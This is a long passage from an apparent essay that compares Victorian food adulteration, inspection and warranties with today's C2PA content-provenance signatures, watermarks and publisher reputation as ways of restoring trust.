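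A guarantee gave buyers little assurance if it did not say who made the product. Olsen (2022), in *A diachronic study of food labels*, reproduces a mustard label from about 1850 that describes the contents as "warranted free from any injurious ingredients" but does not name the manufacturer, so a disappointed customer would not have known which firm to avoid. Olsen suspects that the mustard still contained harmless fillers, which the wording allowed.

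### Cadbury, Heinz and the grocery chains

*The Lancet*'s opinion was useful to advertisers such as Cadbury because the journal did not sell food. Cocoa beans are more than half fat, and the fat does not mix well with water or milk, so manufacturers added starches such as sago and arrowroot. Some also added brick dust. Cadbury adopted a process that squeezed out about half the fat and made fillers unnecessary. Olsen reports that in 1866 the firm decided to drop its adulterated cocoas and sell only the new product. It advertised this as "Absolutely Pure" and quoted *The Lancet*, which had called it "the standard of highest purity at present attainable in cocoa".

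The claim was credible partly because a rival or a journalist could have a chemist look for starch in the tin. Besides relying on its brand, Cadbury lobbied for years for a law to distinguish pure cocoa from mixtures, and the 1875 Act made manufacturers declare what they had added. Cadbury's competitor Fry's then sold a cocoa "combined with other perfectly pure and wholesome ingredients". Both companies could call their products pure, but buyers could tell from the declaration which one was a mixture.

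In the United States, H. J. Heinz used the slogan "pure food", grew its own vegetables and invited customers into its factory to watch the work and taste the products. Visitors could see that the factory was clean that day, but they couldn't see whether a preservative was safe.

Law and Libecap add that grocery chains such as A&P and Kroger grew partly because shoppers wanted assurance about quality. A chain had more to lose than a corner shop, since a scandal at one branch could drive customers away from the rest. But a well-known name did not always mean good conditions. Law and Libecap list Swift among the firms building a reputation for quality. Swift was also one of the big companies in the Chicago meatpacking industry, whose filth Upton Sinclair described in *The Jungle*.

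### Shops that belonged to their customers

Consumer co-operatives removed much of the motive for cheating. The best-known early one opened in Rochdale, in northern England, in 1844. Members owned the shop and received its profits in proportion to what they spent there. If such a shop watered its milk, the extra profit of fourpence a gallon would go back to the customers it had cheated.

A dishonest manager or supplier could still cheat the members, so co-operatives needed tests as well. Stanziani and Atkins list the Co-operative Wholesale Society, which supplied the local shops, among the organizations that dominated British milk research.

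Honest shops could also lose business to shops that sold adulterated food because of customers' tastes. Olsen notes that many people had consumed adulterated tea, coffee and bread for so long that they preferred them to the pure versions.

### Dairies and their farmers

The reputation model fits trade between large dairies and their farmers better than trade between shops and families. A dairy bought from the same farmers every day, knew their names and could test their milk. A farmer who watered the milk was likely to lose the contract quickly, so even a small premium could make honesty worthwhile.

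Atkins gives the example of S. W. Farmer, a large Wiltshire producer who supplied the Aylesbury Dairy Company with 1,500 gallons of milk a day. The contract required at least 8.75 per cent solids other than fat, which Farmer claimed to meet with little difficulty. Atkins writes that conscientious farmers now earned a premium for quality, a profitable alternative to watering their milk. Another big firm, the Great Western and Metropolitan Dairies, required 3.5 per cent fat, half a percentage point more than the later legal minimum.

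The big dairies ran far more tests than the local authorities did, but these tests gave customers less protection. Families had no contract that set a minimum fat content and no laboratory to check it, so they still depended on the dairy's honesty and on the public analyst.

Customers could learn little from a dairy's reputation, as the use of preservatives shows. Aylesbury's contracts banned them, but the company's own chemist told an official inquiry that the milk trade at the time could not manage without them. Welford's, another prestigious London dairy, refused to give evidence, which Atkins takes as a sign of guilt.

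### Warranties

Strict liability was hard on honest shopkeepers, who could be guilty of selling watered milk even if the farmer had added the water. Atkins notes that courts sometimes convicted retailers for what their suppliers had done. Under the 1875 Act, a retailer could avoid conviction by proving that the goods had come with a written warranty, that the retailer had no reason to doubt it, and that nobody in the shop had altered the goods.

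Suppose a farmer sends a churn of milk to a London wholesaler with a signed warranty that it is whole. The wholesaler sells it to a shop with a similar warranty. An inspector buys a pint there, and the public analyst finds 15 per cent added water. The shopkeeper produces the wholesaler's warranty and the wholesaler produces the farmer's, so the authorities can trace the milk back to the farm. Everyone along the chain has a reason to choose trustworthy suppliers.

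These papers recorded what each person had promised, but not who had added the water. The farmer could say that the milk was whole when it left the railway station, and testing a pint bought in London could not disprove this, because somebody could have watered the milk on the journey if the churn was unsealed. The shopkeeper also had a defence, and so had less reason to test the next delivery.

Atkins reports that after the 1899 Act a court had to suspend a criminal prosecution if the retailer produced a warranty, leaving only civil proceedings against the supplier. This defence became common. Atkins concludes that it must have reduced conviction rates but does not estimate by how much. The share of adulterated milk samples that led to a prosecution fell from 61 per cent in 1891–92 to 43 per cent in 1913–14. Warranties may explain part of that fall, but toning also made fraud harder to prove.

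A warranty was also worth no more than the firm that signed it. After a 1902 court case, an adulterator could form a company to escape personal liability, then dissolve it to escape the fine. Klein and Leffler's model rules out this kind of fresh start.

Large dairy companies had enough bargaining power to insist on warranties, but small shops often did not. Stanziani and Atkins argue that the lawsuits over milk replaced decades of informal trust in the trade with complicated contracts.

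### Private seals of approval

A seal from an independent tester can help customers who don't know the brand, but somebody has to pay for the tests. *Good Housekeeping*, an American women's magazine, began testing household products in 1900 and introduced a seal of approval in 1909. Harvey Wiley took charge of its laboratory after leaving the government in 1912. The magazine paid for the tests and earned its money partly from advertisers, so rejecting a product could cost it income, but readers would have had no reason to value a seal that every advertiser could get. In 1941 the Federal Trade Commission ordered the magazine to stop using seals and guarantees that overstated its testing.

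The American Medical Association (AMA), the main doctors' organization, set up a council in 1905 to evaluate drugs. Manufacturers submitted their products and had to reveal the ingredients, and the AMA's chemists checked some of their claims. The AMA paid for this work, and its journal came to refuse advertisements for drugs the council had not accepted. This refusal gave manufacturers a commercial reason to co-operate, because they wanted to reach doctors.

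Doctors could understand the council's reports better than most patients could. But the scheme was voluntary, so Massengill was able to sell Elixir Sulfanilamide even though the council had not accepted it.

### Were brands enough without a law?

The best case for brands comes from recent work on American whiskey. Distillers sold aged "straight" whiskey, while firms called rectifiers flavoured plain alcohol to imitate it at lower cost. Saloons and shops often poured whiskey from open barrels, so a dealer could dilute it or substitute something cheaper. *Essays on the Political Economy of Regulation* (Scheck, 2024) uses newspaper advertisements to show how sellers tried to reassure customers before the 1906 Act.

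Some distillers relied on a distinctive taste. Whiskey from Bourbon County, Kentucky, got its red colour and some of its flavour from charred barrels. But rectifiers learned to imitate regional styles. Brand names helped, but a dishonest dealer could refill a branded barrel. Distillers then appointed exclusive local dealers, but some other shops falsely claimed to be sole agents. In 1904 Jack Daniel's had to warn Nashville customers about these false claims in an advertisement.

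Sealed bottles worked better. Old Forester sold bottled whiskey from the 1870s, and another company told customers in 1884 to look for a cap with its name, a name moulded into the glass and a signature on the label. Bottles were expensive until 1903, when a machine began to make them cheaply. Federal rules also restricted bottling until 1893 by requiring containers of at least five gallons for whiskey from bonded warehouses.

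Scheck argues that these methods helped keep the market from collapsing like the one in Akerlof's model. Scheck's co-author Daniel Smith goes further in Econlib's *Straight Whiskey and Dirty Politics*, arguing that the 1906 Act mainly protected straight whiskey distillers from cheaper competitors. Spirit consumption rose from 1886 to 1913, except during the depression of the 1890s. A search of old newspapers found 25 chemical tests of whiskey between 1850 and 1906, few of which detected poison. Recipe books for rectifiers rarely included known poisons, and some authors pointed out that keeping customers alive was more profitable.

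This is good evidence that rectified whiskey was less dangerous than its enemies claimed, but weaker evidence that buyers got what they asked for. Rectified whiskey made up 50 to 90 per cent of sales, and a customer who paid for aged whiskey and got flavoured alcohol was cheated, even if it was safe to drink. Steady sales don't prove that buyers got what they asked for either, because Londoners kept buying milk when most of it was watered. The advertisements show what sellers promised, but nobody has compared those promises with what was in the bottles.

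Law and Libecap doubt that brands and chains were enough for credence goods. Customers could punish a company for stale biscuits, but they could not tell whether a preservative had slowly damaged their health or a cheaper ingredient had replaced a better one. In the table's terms, the yearly chance of discovery was close to zero, and no affordable premium would have made up for that.

The whiskey and cocoa cases partly support both sides. Sellers found ways to assure quality without being forced to, and competitors used the law against one another. But most customers could not do the chemistry needed to check Cadbury's claim, and the company still wanted a law. Brands probably worked best when independent tests gave them a reputation to defend.

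### Who gained least

Poor families gained the least from these changes. Atkins found the most persistent adulteration in the small general shops of the slums, where poor families bought loose goods on credit. Better systems also cost more. The Manchester Pure Milk Supply Company made its farmers cool their milk with ice, but this was expensive, and only middle-class customers bought the milk.

Debt also removed the threat that cheated customers would shop elsewhere, which reputation depends on. A shopkeeper would lose little trade by cheating customers who owed him money and could not get credit from anyone else. This may help explain why regular customers got worse milk than strangers, though shopkeepers may also have feared that a stranger was an inspector.

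## Can signed provenance and known publishers carry trust online?

Signed provenance can show which camera or software handled a photograph and whether anyone has altered the file since, but not whether the picture is misleading. Viewers still need a reason to believe whoever published it. A known publisher can provide that reason if it would lose more from being caught in a lie than it would gain from telling it. In 2026 the technology still has serious weaknesses, and most pictures online carry no provenance record.

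### From the camera to the reader

Suppose the photographer, picture editor and local newspaper behind the earlier photograph of a flooded high street all use tools that follow version 2.4 of the C2PA standard, published in April 2026.

When the photographer takes a picture, the camera runs the image through a hash function, which turns any file into a short number called a hash. Changing a single pixel produces a completely different hash, and nobody has a practical way to make a second file with the same hash. C2PA compares a picture and its record to two puzzle pieces that fit only each other.

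The camera then writes statements about the picture. These must include the hash and a list of actions, which at this stage is just "created". They can also give the time, the place and the camera model.

Next, the camera signs the statements with a private key, a secret number stored in the camera. This produces a digital signature, a code that only someone with the private key can create but anyone can check with the matching public key. The camera then embeds the statements and signature in the file as a manifest, the technical name for a Content Credential.

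A public key is only a number, so the reader's software also needs a certificate to identify whose it is. A certificate is a statement, signed by a company called a certificate authority, that links the key to a particular product or firm. Web browsers use the same kind of certificate to check that they have reached the right website. C2PA publishes a trust list of the authorities it accepts.

If the camera is online, it can also have an outside service sign the current time. *Trust lists*, a guide from the Content Authenticity Initiative, which maintains software for the standard, compares this service to a notary.

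| Step | What the new manifest contains | Whose key signs it |
|---|---|---|
| The camera takes the picture | "Created", the time and the original's hash | The camera's |
| The picture editor crops it | "Cropped" and the cropped version's hash | The editing software's |
| The newspaper publishes it | "Published" and the published version's hash | The newspaper's publishing system's |

Each new manifest travels with the earlier ones. A reader's software recomputes the hash of the published picture, checks the latest signature and checks whether its certificate traces back to the trust list. According to C2PA's *Content Credentials Deployment Guidance* (2026), the result is "trusted" if all three checks pass. If the record is intact but the signer is not on the list, the result is only "valid". Anyone can make their own certificate, so a forger's record can also be "valid".

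Once a picture has been cropped, the reader cannot check it against the camera's hash, and the file usually does not include the original. The reader has to rely on the editing software's record that it checked the camera's manifest when it opened the file, and of what it found. A Victorian shopkeeper relied on a wholesaler's warranty in much the same way.

The chain can also have gaps. If the picture editor crops the photograph in a program that doesn't support C2PA, the crop isn't recorded, and whoever signs next implicitly vouches for it. So in practice, readers depend mostly on the last signer.

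### What a trusted record proves

A trusted record shows that the file was last signed with a key belonging to an accepted certificate and that its protected parts have not changed since. This is useful evidence against tampering, but the flood could still be fake. Someone could photograph a screen showing an AI-generated flood, and a camera working normally would sign the result as a photograph.

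The signing key usually belongs to a device or program, not a person. C2PA left the identity of people and organizations out of the core standard to protect privacy, though extensions let a photographer or newspaper add a name. Without a name, the reader may learn only which software exported the picture. A product's certificate can show that its maker met C2PA's requirements, but not that the product's user is honest.

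C2PA gives somewhat mixed advice about pictures with no record. In its explainer, it answers "Maybe" when asked whether people should distrust them, and adds that it does not want a two-tier system. Under the 2026 guidance, users should treat content with missing or invalid credentials "cautiously". If 5 per cent of genuine pictures had records, this caution would apply to the other 95 per cent.

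### Records that get lost

Taking a screenshot of the flood picture creates a new file without a manifest. Social media platforms also often remove or break manifests when they resize and compress pictures.

C2PA's remedy is to keep a copy of the manifest online and find it again with a watermark or a fingerprint. Kazempourradi and colleagues found that at least one of the two worked for 69 per cent of altered image copies. But a compressed copy no longer matches the original hash, so the software can show only that the copy resembles a picture the newspaper signed, not that every detail is the same. C2PA therefore recommends that a person review any manifest found through a fingerprint.

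Fingerprints can also lead to the wrong record. Kazempourradi and colleagues say a service holding millions of items needs a false match rate of one in 10 million comparisons or lower. Even at that rate, a search through 10 million pictures would produce one false match on average. The best fingerprint in their tests found 75.5 per cent of altered images at that rate, but its makers had trained it on data restricted to non-commercial use. The best one with a permissive licence found 65 per cent.

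Watermarks and fingerprints can also interfere with each other. In 62 per cent of images, adding a watermark changed one standard fingerprint so much that it no longer matched. A service would presumably have to add the watermark before computing the fingerprint.

### A camera that signed a fake

In August 2025 Nikon released software that let its Z6 III camera sign photographs. About a week later the company confirmed a fault in the new function. Adam Horshack had shown that the camera could put a genuine Nikon signature on an AI-generated image.

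Nikon suspended the service, revoked the certificates and said nobody should rely on them any more. But according to PetaPixel's *Nikon Can’t Fully Solve the Z6 III’s C2PA Problems Alone* (2025), a complete fix also required changes to the tools that check signatures. *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* reports that months later, Adobe's checking tool still showed the signature on an AI image as valid, while another certified tool showed it as invalid. Neither indicated that Nikon had revoked the certificate.

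Revocation can also hurt honest photographers. Nikon revoked all the certificates it had issued before the suspension, which would include those used to sign any genuine pictures.

A stolen key causes a similar problem, because the thief's signatures look exactly like the owner's until somebody notices and reports the theft. Young and colleagues therefore want C2PA to update its lists of trusted signers regularly as incidents come to light.

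### When the record and the watermark disagree

A signature protects whatever the signer chose to state, even if it is misleading. Nemecek, He and colleagues (2026), in *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking*, tested what happens when a manifest leaves out the use of AI. They generated 500 images, added an invisible watermark that identified them as AI-generated, and signed copies with a manifest that mentioned only an edit.

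Both the signatures and the watermarks passed their checks. The signatures passed because the standard does not require signers to disclose that AI made an image. A viewer who looked only at the signed record would have had no warning, and the team knew of no service that compared the record with the watermark.

The researchers propose checking the watermark and the signed record together, and flagging any image that has an AI watermark but whose record doesn't mention AI. This method classified all 3,500 test images correctly, including some that the researchers had compressed, cropped or put through a simulated screenshot before signing.

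The perfect score is partly due to the set-up. The team had added the watermark and knew which one to look for, whereas a platform would need to read many companies' watermarks. They also signed with their own certificate, so C2PA's tool would have displayed these records as valid but not trusted. The check does not work if the forger's generator adds no watermark. Still, it is simple and can catch a mistake that separate checks cannot.

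An accurate record can also mislead. Suppose someone uses an AI tool to remove a piece of litter from the genuine flood photograph, and the tool correctly records that AI edited the picture. If a platform reduces this record to the label "AI-generated or modified", the official who neglected the drains has an excuse to dismiss the photograph. Young and colleagues recommend showing which part of the picture changed and, where possible, a small copy of the original.

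### The 2026 critique

*Verifying Provenance of Digital Media*, published in April 2026, is the most serious technical criticism of C2PA so far. Most of the team work at the University of Maryland, Baltimore County, and one works at the US National Security Agency. They concluded that the standard meets neither of C2PA's own security claims, which are that certified software can detect tampering with the record and with the protected parts of the file.

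They also judged it against three goals of their own. The camera and the reader's software should agree on the time, different checking tools should give the same result, and the signature should protect the whole file. C2PA had not promised any of these, so failing them is less damning, but someone checking a news photograph would want all three.

The most important finding is that C2PA makes checking for revoked certificates optional, even though a compromised key makes every other protection useless. The check is optional partly for privacy, since asking an authority about a certificate can reveal what someone is looking at. The critics answer that software could download a list of revoked certificates, which would reveal less, but the standard forbids this.

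They also found that someone can replace the outside service's time stamp without detection, because nothing in the signed data refers to it. An honest service stamps only the current time, so the obvious misuse is to make an old picture look recent, for example to pass off last year's flood as this week's. A date signed by the camera itself should still contradict the new stamp.

A third problem is that the standard allows parts of a file to be left unprotected by the signature, so that people can later remove private details. Google's Pixel 10 Pro stored the location in one of these unprotected parts. The team changed the location in a photo taken with the phone, and a certified tool displayed the false location without a warning.

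Provenance records can also expire. An image from a pilot by Arizona's Secretary of State passed its checks in January 2025 but failed a year later, although the file had not changed. American law requires officials to keep election records for 22 months.

### C2PA's answers

C2PA had addressed several of these issues in a paper the previous September (C2PA, 2025). It pointed out that the same kind of certificate has protected websites and PDF documents for decades. It also explained that a publisher can keep a record valid for longer by adding a new time stamp before the certificate expires. Doing so might have saved the Arizona image. For revocation, C2PA recommended storing evidence of the certificate's status in the manifest.

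These measures help careful publishers keep their own records in order. They do less for a reader looking at a forgery, because a forger using a compromised key has no reason to follow them. The critics accept that the underlying cryptography is well tested but object to how C2PA has put it together, so pointing to the long history of certificates doesn't answer their objection.

C2PA also cites two outside reviews. One is guidance on Content Credentials from the NSA (2025) and partner agencies, so the NSA's name appears on both sides of the argument.

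The full study behind the critique mainly analysed C2PA version 2.2. Its team report that version 2.3, released in January 2026, and the Pixel 10 Pro adopted some of their suggestions, but that version 2.4 addressed none of their concerns. C2PA's July 2026 guidance does not mention the critique.

The critics advise against relying on C2PA for now in journalism, financial disclosures or legal evidence. This seems right where the C2PA record would be the main evidence that a picture is genuine. But a newspaper that has already checked a photograph loses little by signing it, as long as it doesn't present the signature as proof.

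### What certification adds

C2PA started a conformance programme in June 2025 to certify cameras, software, checking tools and certificate authorities. A company signs a legal agreement and submits evidence that its product follows the standard. By 14 May 2026, 54 products from 31 companies had passed. More than 120 other companies had expressed interest, and there was a queue.

The case for the programme is that readers' software needs a way to decide which signers to accept. Before the programme, C2PA used an interim list, which it froze on 1 January 2026. C2PA says certificate authorities on the new list must follow stricter rules. Certificates can now also include a product's security level, so software can treat a well-protected camera differently from an app on an ordinary phone.

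The critics reply that certification relies largely on what companies report about themselves. According to their study, nobody examines a product's source code or tests how it works, and the programme sets no security requirements for tools that check signatures. This may help explain why two certified tools gave opposite results for the Nikon signature. The serial numbers on American food packets after 1906 had a worse version of this weakness, because the government issued them without testing anything.

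C2PA calls certification an "independent signal" that a product works correctly, which seems too strong if the critics are right about the process. However, they examined an early version of the programme, and C2PA may have tightened it since. Even a self-reported scheme has some value if C2PA removes products that turn out to be faulty. The independent security audits that the critics recommend would make certification much more convincing.

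### Which results deserve confidence

Microsoft helped found C2PA, but the assessment by Young and colleagues is cautious. They considered a favourable case in which a secure data centre creates and signs a picture, adds a watermark and stores a fingerprint, with the watermark and fingerprint both linked to a copy of the manifest. Checking the manifest can give three results, and checking the watermark and the fingerprint can give five each. The team identified 60 combinations of results that errors and attacks could produce.

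Only 20 of these justify high confidence, and all 20 come down to the first two rows of this table.

| What the software finds | Confidence |
|---|---|
| The manifest is in the file, and its signature and hash check out | High |
| The manifest is missing, but a watermark leads to a stored copy whose hash matches the file | High |
| A watermark leads to a stored copy, but the hash does not match | Low |
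| Only the fingerprint matches | Very low |
| Nothing matches | None |

The second row covers a platform that removes the manifest but does not change the picture. A screenshot or a compressed copy belongs in the third row at best. Showing the public only high-confidence results, as Young and colleagues recommend, would therefore leave out many of the copies people share.

Some combinations are far more common than others, so 20 out of 60 does not mean that a third of pictures would pass. Young and colleagues expect most files to fall in the last row until more companies adopt the standard. They also expect that the most capable attackers, such as governments, could defeat all three methods.

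Young and colleagues report that an ordinary offline camera cannot produce a high-confidence record, their most awkward finding for news photography. A data centre protects its keys with many layers of security, but a camera is in the hands of its owner, who may want to tamper with it. They say manufacturers need to build a secure enclave, a protected area of the hardware, into each device. The standard therefore currently works better for AI pictures from companies that choose to disclose them than for photographs that need to be proved real.

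### Who uses it

C2PA reported more than 300 participating organizations and individuals in September 2025, but membership is a poor indicator of how many pictures carry provenance records. The table gives examples of actual use.

| Group | Examples | Date of information |
|---|---|---|
| Cameras | Leica M11-P, Canon EOS R1 and R5 Mark II, Nikon Z6 III (Nikon suspended its service in September 2025) | January 2026 |
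| Phones | Google Pixel 10 | January 2026 |
| Editing software | Adobe Photoshop | 2026 |
| Platforms that display records | LinkedIn, YouTube | July 2026 |
| Publishers | The US Defense Department's media service | July 2026 |

Sony has also added support for the standard to some cameras, and BBC Verify has published a signed video. Version 2.3 extended the standard to live video and plain text documents.

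Nemecek and colleagues cite a survey in which only 38 per cent of AI image generators had adequate watermarking. That figure covers watermarks, not C2PA records, but it suggests that many companies had done little to make their output identifiable.

Adoption has to be high at every stage for a complete record to survive. If half of cameras, half of editing programs, half of newspapers and half of platforms supported the standard, and these choices were independent, only one picture in 16 would reach readers with its whole history. Platforms also display records in very different ways, which makes the records harder to understand.

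A newspaper can still sign a picture when it publishes it, without waiting for everyone else, even if the camera added no provenance data. Readers then have the newspaper's word for where the picture came from, and they can trust that claim as much as they trust the newspaper.

### The publisher as a brand

Signatures make it harder to impersonate a publisher. Anyone can put the local newspaper's logo on a fake flood picture, but an impostor cannot produce the newspaper's signature without its key. In a similar example from C2PA's explainer, a reader who already knows a publisher can confirm that a picture came from it unaltered. A reader who doesn't know the signer learns very little from the same check.

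The signature also makes it harder for the newspaper to escape blame for publishing a fake. Anyone with a signed copy can show where it came from, and the newspaper can't claim that someone else used its logo. In Klein and Leffler's model of reputation, this raises the chance that customers discover cheating.

Suppose a newspaper makes £200,000 a year in profit from its subscribers and could save £300,000 in one year by inventing stories instead of reporting them. At an interest rate of 5 per cent, its future profits are worth £4 million. If every subscriber would leave after exposure, inventing stories is not worthwhile if the chance of exposure is above 7.5 per cent. If only a third would leave, the chance has to be above 22.5 per cent.

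This only works if readers care enough to leave an unreliable publisher, but the reliability ratings that Aslett and colleagues tested made little difference to what people read. The newsletter experiment by Adena, Alabrese and colleagues suggests that an honest newspaper may also lose readers who mistake its real photographs for AI-generated images.

The opposite could also happen. When fakes become more common, a random post becomes less reliable, so a newspaper that checks its pictures becomes more useful by comparison. Readers could trust the newspaper slightly less than before and still use it more, because the alternatives have become much worse.

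It is less clear that audiences would pay for verification. Checking pictures costs money, but a free website can repeat the newspaper's findings within minutes. The BBC's audiences want to know how someone verified a picture, but that doesn't show they would pay for a subscription, so the subscription profits in the example are an assumption.

### The case for human curation

Another approach is to have people choose what is worth seeing, instead of testing every post. *Stemming the Flood of Information Pollution* (Hopke, 2026) suggests that human curation and personal contact may be part of the solution. Hopke argues that fact-checkers cannot keep up by checking fakes one at a time, and that social media algorithms make the problem worse by rewarding posts that provoke strong emotions.

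Hopke's main example comes from Quilicura, a community on the edge of Santiago in Chile where technology companies have been building data centres. On 31 January 2026, residents ran a "chatbot" in which people answered the questions, and they received 25,000 questions in 12 hours. This shows that many people were curious about a free and unusual event, but not that they would choose human answers every day. Hopke presents an argument without audience data and accepts that the benefits of curation remain to be seen.

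Hopke's definition of pollution is also too broad for an editor to use. It includes all fake or altered AI content, even if the content is labelled and regardless of the creator's intent. That would include the AI presenters that helped protect Venezuelan journalists. To serve readers well, an editor has to ask whether a report is true and useful, which requires more judgement than asking whether AI made it.

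The better argument for curation is that it leaves fewer pictures to check. A platform has to deal with everything its users upload, but a newspaper that prints 50 pictures a day has to check only those 50, plus the ones it rejects. If each check takes half an hour, the 50 pictures take 25 hours, or about three people's working day. For a picture of a flooded street, staff can phone the photographer, compare the street with older pictures and ask the council whether it flooded that day, none of which a signature or a detector can do. However, the newspaper will leave out some genuine pictures because nobody had time to check them.

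## Did inspection reduce adulteration, and did trust return?

British food became much purer between the 1870s and 1914, and inspection was probably one of the main reasons. Bread, beer and tea improved within about thirty years of the first Act, but milk took about fifty. It is harder to tell whether buyers came to trust their food, because nobody surveyed them.

### What each Act added

Parliament passed four main Acts against adulteration.

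| Act | What it added | What it still lacked |
|---|---|---|
| 1860 | Councils could appoint public analysts | Official sampling |
| 1872 | Official sampling | A way to convict without proving intent |
| 1875 | Strict liability | A way to make idle councils take samples |
| 1899 | A duty to take samples, which central government could enforce | A minimum fine |

Under the 1860 Act, an analyst had to wait for a suspicious customer to bring in a sample and pay for the test. Only seven analysts took office in twelve years, and most did very little. Charles Cameron in Dublin was the exception, and he won many convictions. Atkins reports that Cameron's department took five times as many milk samples over the next decade as the rest of the United Kingdom combined.

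The committee of MPs that reviewed the 1872 Act two years later found that milk had "greatly improved in quality, wherever the Act has been enforced". It also found that some analysts had set their standards too high and treated sellers unjustly.

The *Sale of Food and Drugs Act, 1875* removed the need to prove intent in ordinary cases of cheating. Section 6 made it an offence, with a maximum fine of £20, to sell food that was not "of the nature, substance, and quality" the buyer had asked for. People who sold food containing something harmful could still avoid conviction by proving that they did not know and could not reasonably have found out, presumably because the penalties were heavier, at up to £50 for a first offence and six months' hard labour for a second.

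The Act also allowed medical officers, inspectors and police constables to buy samples for testing, and a shopkeeper who refused to sell one risked a £10 fine. Private buyers could have food tested too, for a fee of up to 10s 6d. The maximum fee was about 250 times the price of the halfpenny's worth of milk that a poor family might buy, and very few private samples reached the analysts.

Central government could order a council to appoint an analyst, but could not make the council send in samples. According to an 1891 report that Atkins cites, the law was virtually inoperative in 22 counties and 19 of the largest towns. The 1899 Act made sampling a duty. If a council neglected it, the Board of Agriculture or the Local Government Board, which supervised councils, could send an officer to do the work and charge the council for it.

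The effect of these Acts is hard to isolate because chemistry, public opinion and the milk trade were all changing at the same time. Still, Dublin got results under a poor law by taking samples, while many councils with a much better law got none because they took hardly any.

### The official results

The Local Government Board collected analysts' results from across England and Wales.

| Period | Samples that failed |
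|---|---|
| 1877–81 | 16.2% |
| 1887–91 | 11.7% |
| 1897–1901 | 9.0% |
| 1910 | 7.6% |

Reports from the time give different starting figures. The Medical Officer of Health for Westminster gave 19.2 per cent for 1877, while his counterpart in the City of London gave 16.2 per cent. An earlier City report shows that 16.2 per cent was the average for 1877 to 1881, which later reports repeated as if it were for 1877 alone. Westminster's figure for 1877 and the City's five-year average can both be right if the other four years averaged about 15.5 per cent.

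The City of London, the capital's small financial district, improved much faster. Its failure rate fell from 13.1 per cent in 1901 to 2.8 per cent in 1910. For milk alone, it fell from 21.2 to 4.2 per cent.

The national totals don't show the difference between milk and other foods. The Victorian Web (1989) reports that a quarter of milk samples were seriously adulterated in 1877, and Atkins puts the rate at just over 10 per cent thirty years later. Over roughly the same period, milk rose from just over 30 per cent of all samples to 47.5 per cent. If about 10 per cent of milk still failed in 1910, the failure rate for everything else must have fallen from about 17 per cent to about 5 per cent.

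Adulteration was even rarer in some foods. Atkins writes that bread, beer and tea were almost free of it by the end of the 1880s, whereas in the early 1850s Hassall had found alum in every loaf he tested.

The failure rate for London's milk fell below 12 per cent nineteen years later than the rate in the rest of England and Wales. Atkins suggests that street sellers were hard to police in a large, anonymous city, and that London increasingly relied on distant farms, whose supply ran short in some seasons.

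### Was the fall real?

The failure rate depended heavily on where and when inspectors bought their samples. In 1891 the Medical Officer of Health for St. Pancras, in north London, had 83 churns of farmers' milk sampled without selection at railway stations. One of them (1.2 per cent) led to a prosecution, compared with 11 of 48 samples from retailers (23 per cent). An inspector who took half of all samples at stations could therefore have cut the overall rate to 12 per cent without any retailer selling purer milk. Anyone counting AI labels today would have a similar problem, because professional publishers and anonymous accounts are likely to give very different results.

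Adulteration was sometimes more common on Sundays, perhaps because fewer inspectors worked then. In one year in the 1890s, 47.5 per cent of London's Sunday milk samples failed, compared with 17.7 per cent of all its milk samples. But in Islington, in north London, 13,900 samples from 1896 to 1920 showed almost no difference between Sundays and weekdays.

Analysts also disagreed about what to report. The *British Food Journal* (1906) describes official figures for 1904 in which 11.1 per cent of milk samples failed. In 14 London districts, analysts reported added water of under 5 per cent in 4.9 per cent of samples. In 15 other districts, they reported it in only 0.56 per cent, mostly because they passed such milk as genuine. In 1908, the Medical Officer of Health for Hammersmith, west London, classed 18 of 205 milk samples as adulterated and another 57 as "inferior". The failure rate was 9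 per cent, or 37 per cent if the inferior milk is included.

This disagreement makes it risky to compare districts, but it probably does not explain the long national decline. The government laboratory raised its minimum for fat in 1894 and again in 1899. A stricter standard should have made more samples fail, yet the overall failure rate kept falling.

A single year's figure for one district means little. The *Report on the vital statistics and sanitary work for the year 1909*, from another part of London, gives failure rates of 10.2 per cent in 1906, 2.6 per cent in 1908 and 8.6 per cent in 1909. According to the City's Medical Officer of Health, the City's analyst, Dr Teed, warned in 1909 that adulteration sometimes seemed to approach "vanishing point, only to break out later with renewed vigour".

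The most serious doubt is whether dealers had switched to toning their milk with separated milk, as Islington's Medical Officer of Health suspected in 1908. But toning would have lowered the milk's average fat content even if every sample passed, and the officer published those averages the same year.

| Where inspectors took the milk | Samples | Average fat | Average other solids |
|---|---|---|---|
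| Railway stations | 120 | 3.88% | 8.73% |
| Elsewhere in the borough, weekdays | 324 | 3.52% | 8.58% |

On weekdays, milk on sale in the borough had about 9 per cent less fat than milk arriving from the farms, and nearly 2 per cent less of the other solids. That suggests dealers were still removing some fat and adding a little water. But before 1872, the average London sample had lost roughly half its fat. The later samples come from one borough, and dealers may have sold regular customers worse milk than they sold inspectors, but the difference is so large that most of the improvement must have been real.

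### Did inspection cause it?

The City's medical officer thought adulteration had fallen "in direct proportion" to the activity of local authorities, but gave no supporting figures. Islington's records allow a rough test, because the borough doubled its milk samples from 206 in 1894 to 413 in 1895.

| Year | Milk samples | Failed | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1894 | 206 | 37 | 17.9% |
| 1895 | 413 | 70 | 16.9% |
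| 1896 | 468 | 50 | 10.6% |
| 1897 | 513 | 49 | 9.5% |

The failure rate hardly moved in 1895 and fell sharply in 1896, as one would expect if dealers noticed that inspectors were catching more people. Taking more samples can also lower the rate without changing anyone's behaviour, if inspectors start with the shops they suspect and then move on to honest ones, but in that case the rate should have dropped in 1895.

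This is only one borough, and London as a whole also improved quickly in those years. Better harvests may explain some of that improvement. Atkins notes that four poor hay crops in the 1890s reduced milk yields, which gave dealers more reason to water their milk.

Nationally, inspectors took one sample for every 1,462 people in 1881 and one for every 330 in 1909. The big dairies' contracts and their own testing must also have helped reduce adulteration. St Pancras decided that public money was better spent on sampling milk in shops than at railway stations, because wholesalers already checked the farmers' milk and could protect themselves. Its medical officer had the impression that the smallest sellers, who sold only a gallon or two a day, cheated most often.

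### What a fine cost a milk dealer

Inspection seems to have worked even though the fines were far too small to make cheating unprofitable. In the two decades before 1914, the average fine was little more than £2, or 480 pence. At the 1807 gain of fourpence a gallon, a dealer could recover that by selling 120 gallons of watered milk, which would take six days for a shop selling 20 gallons a day.

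The two figures date from about a century apart. A price from the 1890s gives a more cautious estimate. Milk then cost about fourpence a quart, or 16 pence a gallon. Several of the watered samples that an analyst found in Camberwell, south London, in 1885 contained about 10 per cent water. Selling that water as milk would have brought in at most 1.6 pence on each gallon sold. At that rate, the dealer would need to sell 300 gallons to recover the fine, which would take the same shop 15 days.

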